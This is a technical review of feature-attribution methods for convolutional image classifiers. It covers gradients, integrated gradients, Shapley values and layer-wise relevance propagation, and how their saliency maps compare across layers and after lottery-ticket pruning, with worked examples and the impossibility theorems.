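# Comparing feature-attribution methods across the layers of convolutional networks and after pruning

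## Convolutional networks, layers, attribution and pruning

Feature attribution methods explain what a trained neural network computed for one input by scoring how much each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, contributed to the output. Pruning removes weights or larger parts from a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Both have long been applied to convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small filters across a picture. A smaller body of research compares a network's attributions before and after pruning.

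### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map, or channel. Later layers apply the same operation to a stack of feature maps. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains that each filter in these layers has a separate kernel for each incoming map and sums the results, so it still produces one map.

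A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows the convolution and replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers, placed at intervals, shrink the maps. Max-pooling over 2×2 windows keeps the largest of four neighbouring values, which halves the height and width. The classification head turns the last feature maps into one score per class, and a softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that sum to one.

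Most of the experiments on attribution and pruning use VGG or ResNet. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions with five pooling steps and three fully connected layers at the end. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are named for their number of weight layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which adds shortcut connections so that a block of layers with input $x$ outputs $F(x)+x$, and training has to fit only the change $F(x)$.

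Spatial resolution falls through the network. After its last pooling layer, VGG-16 has reduced a 224×224 image with three colour channels to 512 feature maps of 7×7 positions each. ResNet reduces the grid to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7 positions a side, mostly by moving some filters two positions at a time. It then averages each 7×7 map to a single number before its one fully connected layer.

Meanwhile each unit comes to depend on more of the image. Its receptive field is the region of the input that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of that region for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer $l$ has kernel width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$ (the distance between neighbouring positions of the kernel), the width after $L$ layers is

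$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Two 3×3 convolutions with stride 1 therefore cover 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels, and three cover 7. Each pooling step doubles the number of pixels that every later layer adds. The table combines Simonyan and Zisserman's layer sizes for VGG-16 with the receptive fields listed in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014).

| Point in VGG-16 | Grid | Feature maps | Receptive field (pixels) | Step between neighbouring units (pixels) |
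|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 1 | 224×224 | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| End of block 2 | 112×112 | 128 | 14 | 2 |
| End of block 3 | 56×56 | 256 | 40 | 4 |
| End of block 4 | 28×28 | 512 | 92 | 8 |
| End of block 5 | 14×14 | 512 | 196 | 16 |
| After the last pooling | 7×7 | 512 | 212 | 32 |

In deeper networks the receptive field is larger than the input image. Araujo and colleagues compute receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, so a unit in the last feature map can depend on every pixel of a 224-pixel image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that a pixel's influence is strongest at the centre of the receptive field and falls off as a Gaussian, so the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

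When a 7×7 grid of scores is stretched over the original image, each cell covers a patch of 32×32 pixels, but the activation behind that cell may depend substantially on pixels outside the patch.

### The attribution problem

Given a trained network, one image and one class score, a feature-attribution method assigns a number to each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define the problem formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let $F$ be the function that the network computes, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the input and $x'$ a baseline, which provides the reference value for an absent feature. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. The baseline is needed because a feature's contribution is measured against its absence, and a network has no built-in way to represent an absent pixel. For object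 recognition, they suggest a black image as the baseline.

A 224×224 colour image has $n$ = 150,528 input numbers. Combining the three scores at each pixel, one per colour channel, gives a saliency map, which displays the attributions as an image. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, others pass the output back through the layers by fixed rules, and others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

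Attributions also depend on which output is being explained. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino et al., 2018) calls this output the quantity of interest, and contrasts the score for "cat" with the difference between the scores for "cat" and "dog". If a patch of fur raises both scores about equally, it matters for the first quantity but hardly at all for the second. The softmax probability is also comparative, since it falls when another class's score rises.

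Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, explain that attribution methods are hard to evaluate because there are no known correct scores for an ordinary trained network. Some researchers have tried to get around this by proposing axioms that any acceptable method must satisfy. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that such axioms are often too restrictive. They instead define attributions for indicator functions, the simplest possible models, and build up to more complex ones. Different choices at that first step lead to several of the existing methods. So at least some of the disagreement between methods comes from different definitions of "contribution", and a more exact calculation would not remove it.

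### Scoring a hidden layer

Nothing in the definition requires the features to be pixels. Rao and colleagues write the network as two functions in sequence,

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}},$$

and treat $f_{\text{pre}}$ as fixed preprocessing. They compute the activations $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$ once and then apply the attribution method to $f_{\text{explain}}$ as if those activations were its input. Any method that works on pixels can be moved to a hidden layer in this way. At the end of block 5 in VGG-16 there are 14×14×512 = 100,352 features to score, and a zero activation can serve as the baseline. Summing over the 512 channels gives a 14×14 map.

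A cut through a network has to include everything that carries information forward at that point. Leino and colleagues use the word "slice" for any partition of a network into two parts that exposes its internals. VGG can be cut at any layer. The safe places to cut a ResNet are between blocks, after the addition, because scoring only the activations inside $F$ in the middle of a block would miss whatever travels along the shortcut.

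The position of the cut determines how much of the network the scores explain. Rao and colleagues point out that people usually apply Grad-CAM, a method that weights feature maps by their gradients, to the last spatial layer, so $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutions and only the head is left to explain. For most gradient methods, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the identity, so the whole network is left to explain. Comparing Grad-CAM with these methods in their usual settings therefore compares different tasks as well as different methods, and explaining the head alone is much easier.

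### Pretrained, fine-tuned and trained from scratch

A pretrained network has already been trained on a large dataset, normally ImageNet, whose standard classification set has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Simonyan and Zisserman released the weights of their two best networks, which had each taken two to three weeks to train on four graphics processors. Downloading such weights saves experimenters from repeating that training. To fine-tune a pretrained network on a new task, they replace the 1,000-class head with one for the new classes and continue training, which may change the earlier layers too. A network trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from the new task's dataset.

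Rao and colleagues study VGG-19 and ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, train a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Results from the ResNet-18 won't necessarily carry over to the networks trained on ImageNet, because a network that distinguishes only ten classes, such as churches and parachutes, can rely on far fewer features.

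In the pruning literature, "fine-tuning" also means training a network further after removing some of its weights. "Retraining" is a less confusing word for this.

### What pruning removes, and when

*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) first distinguishes methods by what they remove. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, in practice by multiplying the weights $W$ element by element with a mask $M$ of zeros and ones. The layers keep their shape and all their feature maps, but the maps are computed from fewer connections. Structured pruning removes whole filters or neurons. In a VGG layer with 512 incoming and 512 outgoing maps, for example, one filter has 3×3×512 = 4,608 weights. Deleting it also deletes its feature map. If the next layer is the same size, each of its 512 filters then loses the 3×3 kernel that applied to that map, which removes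 another 4,608 weights in total.

Structured pruning leaves a narrower network that runs faster on ordinary hardware, while the scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning need special software or chips to save any time. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) reports that structured pruning typically gives lower accuracy at the same sparsity, because the regular pattern constrains what it can remove. Structured pruning may also remove whole channels, so attributions in hidden layers can't always be matched channel by channel with those in the dense (unpruned) network, as they can after unstructured pruning. Saliency maps at the input stay the same size either way.

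A pruning criterion determines the order in which weights or filters are removed. The most common criterion is magnitude, which removes the weights closest to zero or the filters with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Other criteria estimate how much removing a weight or filter would change the training loss. The results also depend on whether the ranking is done within each layer or across the whole network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that the first convolutional layer of VGG-19 has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million. Pruning all layers at the same rate turns the small ones into bottlenecks, so for their deeper networks they rank all convolutional weights together.

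The sparsity of a network is the fraction of its weights or filters that have been removed. Not every paper reports this fraction. Frankle and Carbin report the fraction of weights that remain, so their 25% means that 75% of the weights were removed.

Pruning can take place before, during or after training. Before training, the weights that the criterion must work from are still random. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* (2021) states that a network pruned after training commonly loses some or even all of its predictive power. Retraining for a number of epochs (passes through the training data) then restores much of the accuracy. Experimenters may prune in one shot or alternate small cuts with retraining. Whether they retrain makes a large difference when studying explanations. If every surviving weight keeps its value from the dense network, any change in a saliency map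 comes from the removal, but retraining changes the surviving weights as well.

### The lottery-ticket procedure

One form of retraining also discards the learned values of the surviving weights. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can be trained alone to the same accuracy as the full network in no more iterations. They search for a winning ticket as follows.

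1. Give the network random initial weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the p% of weights with the smallest magnitude, which yields a mask $m$.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.
5. Train the sparse network $m \odot \theta_0$.

The iterative version repeats the cycle. For example, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves about 21% after seven rounds. Cheng and colleagues class the procedure as pruning after training because the mask comes from a trained network, even though the final network starts from initial values.

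In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, Frankle and Carbin found that winning tickets kept the dense network's accuracy until about 3% of the weights remained. With the same mask but new random weights, accuracy fell below the dense network's when 21% of the weights remained, so the original initial values evidently mattered. Winning tickets were harder to find in larger networks. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Frankle and Carbin found none at the usual learning rate unless training began with a gradual warm-up. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 subnetwork reset to its initial weights reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the dense network and only 0.3 above the same mask with new random weights.

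The remedy was rewinding, which resets the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that rewinding to a point 4.4% of the way through training let ResNet-50 lose 70% of its weights with no drop in accuracy. Rewinding was still the standard for accuracy when *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) compared methods on a small ResNet with 1.44% of its weights left. Rewinding reached 80.9% accuracy after 3,058 epochs of computation, while the paper's own method of searching for a good mask reached 80.3% after 320 epochs.

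It is not settled how much a winning ticket depends on its particular initial weights. For structured pruning, the survey *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing* (2022) finds no apparent difference between resetting the weights to their initial values and drawing new ones. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), which tests networks that learn a distribution for each weight, finds that winning tickets are the most accurate overall. But in ResNet-18 and VGG-11, new weights or a reshuffled mask did about as well, provided each layer kept the same fraction of its connections. If quite different subnetworks can reach the same accuracy, accuracy alone is weak evidence that a pruned network relies on the same image features as the dense one.

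Retraining also introduces differences that pruning does not cause. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from identical initial weights and varied only the random order and augmentation of the data. In every network except the smallest, the copies reached separate solutions, and averaging their weights gave a network that did no better than guessing. Some of the difference between the saliency maps of a dense network and its winning ticket could therefore also appear between two dense networks.

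### Two questions about one set of maps

Research on attribution and pruning addresses two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether an attribution method's scores are faithful to what the network computes. Rao and colleagues study this by holding the network fixed and varying the method and the layer. The second is whether pruning makes a network easier to describe. Suwal and colleagues hold the methods fixed, prune a ResNet-18 by the lottery-ticket procedure, and check whether its saliency maps become more concentrated and more faithful. Answering the second question depends on answering the first, because a method that describes neither the original nor the pruned network correctly can still produce a more concentrated map for the pruned one.

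## Gradients, path integrals and Shapley values

The main ways of scoring input features use either the slope of the network's output or the change in the output when features are missing. A function of two features is enough to show how their results differ:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1).$$

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure the evidence for a class in two patches of an image. The class score rises with the total evidence, up to a maximum of 1. The input to explain is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Either patch alone would also give a score of 1.

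### Gradients at the input

The plain gradient scores each feature by the slope of the class score $F$ at the input:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass gives its slope with respect to every input number. At (2, 1) the example function is flat, because $x_1 + x_2$ is 3 and a small change in either feature has no effect, so the gradient is 0 for both features. This is correct for small changes but doesn't explain the rise from 0 to 1, a problem known as saturation.

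Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, $a_i = x_i \, \partial F(x)/\partial x_i$. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, justify the multiplication with a forecast of capital, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for an investor who puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment, while the products, $105,000 and $10,000, show that most of the capital comes from the first. They call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. The product is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so this method also gives 0 and 0 at (2, 1).

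SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, about 8% of the noisy copies of (2, 1) land where $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1 and the slope is 1, so each feature gets about 0.08. With $\sigma = 0.5$, each gets about 0.002. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), shows that this average approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the network. A common variant averages absolute values, and its result is not the gradient of any blurred network. SmoothGrad removes much of the speckle from gradient maps, but it requires $N$ forward and backward passes and a choice of noise level.

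### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$z(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x, \qquad a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z(\alpha)\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $z(\alpha)$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The scores are the average of the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points on that line, multiplied by $x - x'$. If the baseline is black, these points are copies of the image at increasing brightness.

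In the example, the points on the line are $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ and their evidence adds up to $3\alpha$. Both slopes are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/3 and 0 after that, so the integral is 1/3 for each feature. Multiplying by the distances travelled, 2 and 1, gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

These scores add up to 1, the whole rise in the output. This property is called completeness, and for the exact integral it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends using it to check the approximation, and reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. In the example, 20 steps give 0.6 and 0.3, whose sum is 10% short, while 100 steps give 0.66 and 0.33, whose sum is 1% short.

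### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players in 1953. For attribution, the players are the $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. In the simplest version, all other features take their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

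The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average change in output when $i$ is added to the features before it, taken over all orderings.

In the example, the two features can be added in either order. If $x_1$ is added first, the output rises from 0 to $f(2, 0) = 1$, and $x_2$ then contributes nothing. If $x_2$ is added first, the output rises from 0 to $f(0, 1) = 1$, and $x_1$ then contributes nothing. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 1/2.

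An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. Sampling replaces the full average with a smaller one:

1. Draw a random ordering of the features and start from the baseline.
2. Switch the features to their real values one at a time, in that order, and credit each with the change in output.
3. Repeat for $M$ orderings and average the credits.

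The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is proportional to $1/M$. Within each ordering the changes add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so completeness holds exactly even with one ordering. In the example, each ordering gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and after 100 orderings the typical error is 0.05.

Evaluating one ordering of $n$ players takes about $n$ forward passes. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image is a player, a single ordering takes far more computation than all of integrated gradients. Grouping the pixels into 49 patches reduces this to about 4,900 passes for 100 orderings. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, evaluates the network with different sets of features present and fits a weighted linear function to the outputs. If it used every set, it would recover the exact Shapley values. The players can also be filters, so Shapley values can be used as a pruning criterion.

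| Method | Scores at (2, 1) | Sum | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 forward and backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 forward and backward pass |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.16 | $N$ forward and backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 1 | 20–300 forward and backward passes |
| Shapley values, exact | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | $2^n$ forward passes |
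| Shapley values, sampled | 1/2, 1/2 on average | 1 | about $n$ forward passes per ordering |

A pixel's Shapley value also depends on how the other pixels are removed. One can set them to a fixed baseline, average the outputs over values taken from other images, or average only over values that are plausible given the remaining pixels. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two averages agree only when features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

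### Why two complete methods disagree

Completeness is a single equation, $a_1 + a_2 = 1$, with two unknowns. Any split of the credit satisfies it.

In the example, the split produced by a rising path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) depends on where the path crosses the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The output grows only until that crossing, and both slopes are 1 up to there. Integrating the gradients along a path that crosses at $(a, 1-a)$ therefore gives $a$ to $x_1$ and $1-a$ to $x_2$. The straight line crosses at (2/3, 1/3). The two Shapley orderings follow the edges of the rectangle and cross at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (1/2, 1/2).

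So integrated gradients give $x_1$ more credit because it contributes to the output twice as fast along the path. Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four corners, where the two features are interchangeable because either one alone takes the output to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a similar example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

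Neither pair of scores can describe everything the function does. In the example, removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it by 1. Scores that matched the individual removals would both be 0, so they could not add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues define Sensitivity-$n$ as the property that the scores of any $n$ features add up to the effect of removing those features together. They prove that the methods they study, which include gradient times input and integrated gradients, satisfy it for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

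### The same example at a hidden layer

The example function can be written as a small network with one hidden unit:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 1 - h.$$

The baseline input (0, 0) switches the unit on, with $h = 1$, and the input (2, 1) switches it off, with $h = 0$. To score the hidden layer, treat $h$ as the feature and choose a baseline activation $h'$. The slope of $f$ with respect to $h$ is −1 everywhere, so integrated gradients give

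$$(0 - h') \times (-1) = h'.$$

The unit's credit depends on the baseline that the experimenter chose. The unit gets 0 if the baseline is a zero activation, and 1 if it is the activation that the baseline input produces. Both results are complete. In the first case, $f$ already equals 1 when $h = 0$, so there is no difference to explain.

The right baseline depends on the question. Deleting the unit, as structured pruning does, fixes its activation at zero. This leaves the output for (2, 1) unchanged, so a credit of 0 is right for measuring the effect of deletion. But the inputs affect the output only through this unit, since the output reaches 1 only when the unit switches off, and a credit of 1 reflects that. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients always gives an inactive unit zero credit, however much its inactivity affects the output.

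Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, which takes the second approach. It moves the input from $x'$ to $x$ and integrates the part of the output change that passes through each hidden unit. The scores in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and here the unit gets 1. In a ReLU network without biases, a zero input produces zero activations at every layer, so the two baselines are the same. Biases (the 1 inside the ReLU in this example) make them differ, so the baseline has to be chosen at every layer.

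### Choosing a baseline and a path

At the input layer, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a tiny adversarial change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant" but still contains plenty of signal. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet these conditions. With a black baseline, however, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the object itself is black.

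Changing the baseline changes both the total attribution and how it is divided between features. If the example's baseline is (0, 1/2), the output rises by only 1/2, and integrated gradients give attributions of 0.4 and 0.1. A different path from the same baseline can only change how the total is divided.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) uses this distinction to examine recent methods that replace the straight line with a curved path produced by an image generator. These methods use curved paths because darkened copies of a photograph may be unlike anything the network saw in training. But they also replace the black baseline with noise, so it is unclear which change is responsible for any improvement. Kavak and Wachinger kept the endpoints, straightened the paths, and found no consistent benefit from curvature. With a diffusion model as the generator,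 straightening improved the benchmark scores in 33 of 48 paired tests and worsened them in 3. With PixelDiT, a generator whose paths are straighter to begin with, it improved the scores in 10 tests and worsened them in 13. Averaging integrated gradients over 16 random noise images, with straight lines and no generator, gave the best results overall, although such rankings depend on how the benchmark blanks out pixels.

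They also show that the path does not affect the attributions for an additive model, in which each feature contributes a separate term to the output. The path can change how credit is divided only among features that interact.

Sarpong and Commey propose a taxonomy that describes an attribution method by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent (the value function), the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and any rule for conserving a quantity as it passes back through the layers. Not every choice applies to every method. Integrated gradients need a reference and a path, while Shapley values need a value function. They conclude that when methods make different choices, a disagreement between them "reflects the choices, not the model". This is slightly too strong, because integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline must agree on an additive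 model. Their disagreement at (2, 1) therefore shows that the features of $f$ interact. The survey's advice to report these choices with every map is still sound.

### What the axioms guarantee

Five axioms recur in arguments for one method over another.

- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Symmetry: features that play the same role get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never affects the output gets zero. This axiom is also known as dummy or Sensitivity(b).
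- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

The plain gradient satisfies all of these axioms except completeness. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all five, so the axioms can't settle their disagreement at (2, 1), but the exact wording of symmetry explains it. For Shapley values, two features must have equal scores if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect, which is true of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example. For integrated gradients, symmetry applies only when the two features also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Since 2 and 1 differ, it doesn't require equal scores here.

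Each method has a uniqueness theorem that holds only under certain conditions. Shapley proved that, for a fixed $v$, his formula is the only one that satisfies completeness, symmetry, null player and linearity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that integrated gradients are the only symmetric method among those that integrate along a single path. If averages over several paths are allowed, Shapley values satisfy the same axioms.

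The null-player guarantee also depends on $v$. If absent pixels take values that are plausible given the pixels present, a pixel the network ignores can receive a nonzero Shapley value because it is correlated with one the network uses.

Implementation invariance holds for scores at the input, but not at hidden units. For inputs that are never negative, the example function also equals $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At (2, 1), integrated gradients assign this network's two hidden units scores of 3 and −2 with either baseline, while the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ remain 2/3 and 1/3. Two networks can thus agree on every image with no negative values and have the same saliency maps, but very different hidden-layer attributions.

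Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who find such axioms too restrictive, object to completeness and null player in particular. Together with linearity, these two axioms force the attributions of any smooth function into the form

$$\nabla F(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder},$$

where $x_0$ is any chosen point and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. This is gradient times input, measured from the baseline, plus a correction that vanishes if the function is linear. Known weaknesses of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act as an edge detector, might therefore carry over to every method that satisfies these axioms. How far they carry over depends on the correction, though. Their bound on it grows with the curvature of the function and with the number of features, so it is a weak constraint for an image classifier with 150,528 inputs.

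### The impossibility theorems

Attributions can be used to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022 preprint, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that methods that are both complete and linear can be no better than guessing at this.

Complete methods can give a feature the same score for functions that behave differently near the input. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare three functions of a single feature, $\min(x, 1)$, $x/2$ and $\min(2x,\ 3 - x)$. Each equals 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1. But near $x = 2$ the first function is flat, the second rises and the third falls, so the plain gradient gives scores of 0, 1/2 and −1.

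The general theorem considers two candidate behaviours of the output while feature $j$ stays within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between them. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. For every complete and linear method, and every decision rule,

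$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the model already achieves equality. The theorem rests on two assumptions besides the axioms.

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is not itself nearly black.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with either behaviour near the input and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

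The proof constructs, for any local behaviour and any desired score, a model that has both. This is possible because a complete method's scores depend on the model's output at the baseline, and the model can vary freely between there and the neighbourhood of the input. Models that behave identically near an image can therefore receive different scores. So a difference between the saliency maps of a dense and a pruned network does not by itself establish that they behave differently near that image.

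This is a worst case over all models in the class, and trained networks might be less affected. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. For the family $ax^n - x$ with random $a$, they prove that, under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley-value estimators, were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

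The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiment changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, while people normally read a saliency map by region. In principle, however, the theorem still applies to reading by region, because it extends to groups of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too steeply.

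### Replies to the theorems

Some researchers have responded by designing methods that violate the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorems as a main motivation for a method whose scores need not add up to the prediction. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, learns scores that matter only relative to one another. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so their sum is meaningless and the method violates completeness. It also violates linearity. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these scores, but that alone is not evidence that they are informative. The plain gradient, for example, also lacks completeness and did no better than guessing on images.

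Another response is to restrict the class of models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. By this standard, even gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point doesn't constrain the function elsewhere. Gradients become informative for functions with low gradients and curvature, and SHAP becomes informative for decision trees of limited depth. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found gradients reliable only for sufficiently small changes. To apply the gradient result to a pretrained image classifier, someone would have to show that the classifier's curvature is low enough over the changes of interest.

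Bilodeau and colleagues prove that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make a method informative about local behaviour. Integrated gradients satisfy both, so Sarpong and Commey read the theorems too broadly when they summarise them as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and many models fit the data about equally well. Averaging attributions over several models restores equal treatment of correlated features, but it no longer ranks them against each other. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and retraining can produce many networks of similar accuracy, so some instability in pixel rankings is expected even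 without pruning.

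## Propagation rules and activation maps

Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values at the input depend only on the function a network computes. Propagation rules also depend on how its layers compute that function. They pass the class score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units below. Activation-map methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, stop at one layer and combine its feature maps into a single image.

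### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method now known as LRP. "Relevance" is its word for attribution. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
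2. Give the output unit of the chosen class a relevance equal to its score before the softmax. Give all other output units zero.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its value.
4. Add up what each lower unit receives, and repeat step 3 until the relevance reaches the pixels.

Let $x_i$ be the activation of a lower unit, $w_{ij}$ its weight into unit $j$ above, and $b_j$ that unit's bias. The basic rule is

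$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

Max-pooling passes all the relevance to the winning activation.

Without biases, the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1 for each unit $j$, so every layer has the same total relevance and the pixel scores sum to the class score. This property is called conservation. Sarpong and Commey state that LRP satisfies conservation by construction and is therefore complete. But when a unit has a bias, a share $b_j/z_j$ is assigned to the bias and never reaches a pixel, so Samek and colleagues describe conservation as approximate.

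The bias can even receive all the relevance. In the network from the previous section, $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and $f = 1 - h$. At the input (2, 1), the hidden unit is off, so $h = 0$ and $f = 1$. The output unit starts with a relevance of 1, and its value is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of $-1 \times 0 = 0$ from $h$. All the relevance therefore goes to the bias, leaving none for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

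### The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules

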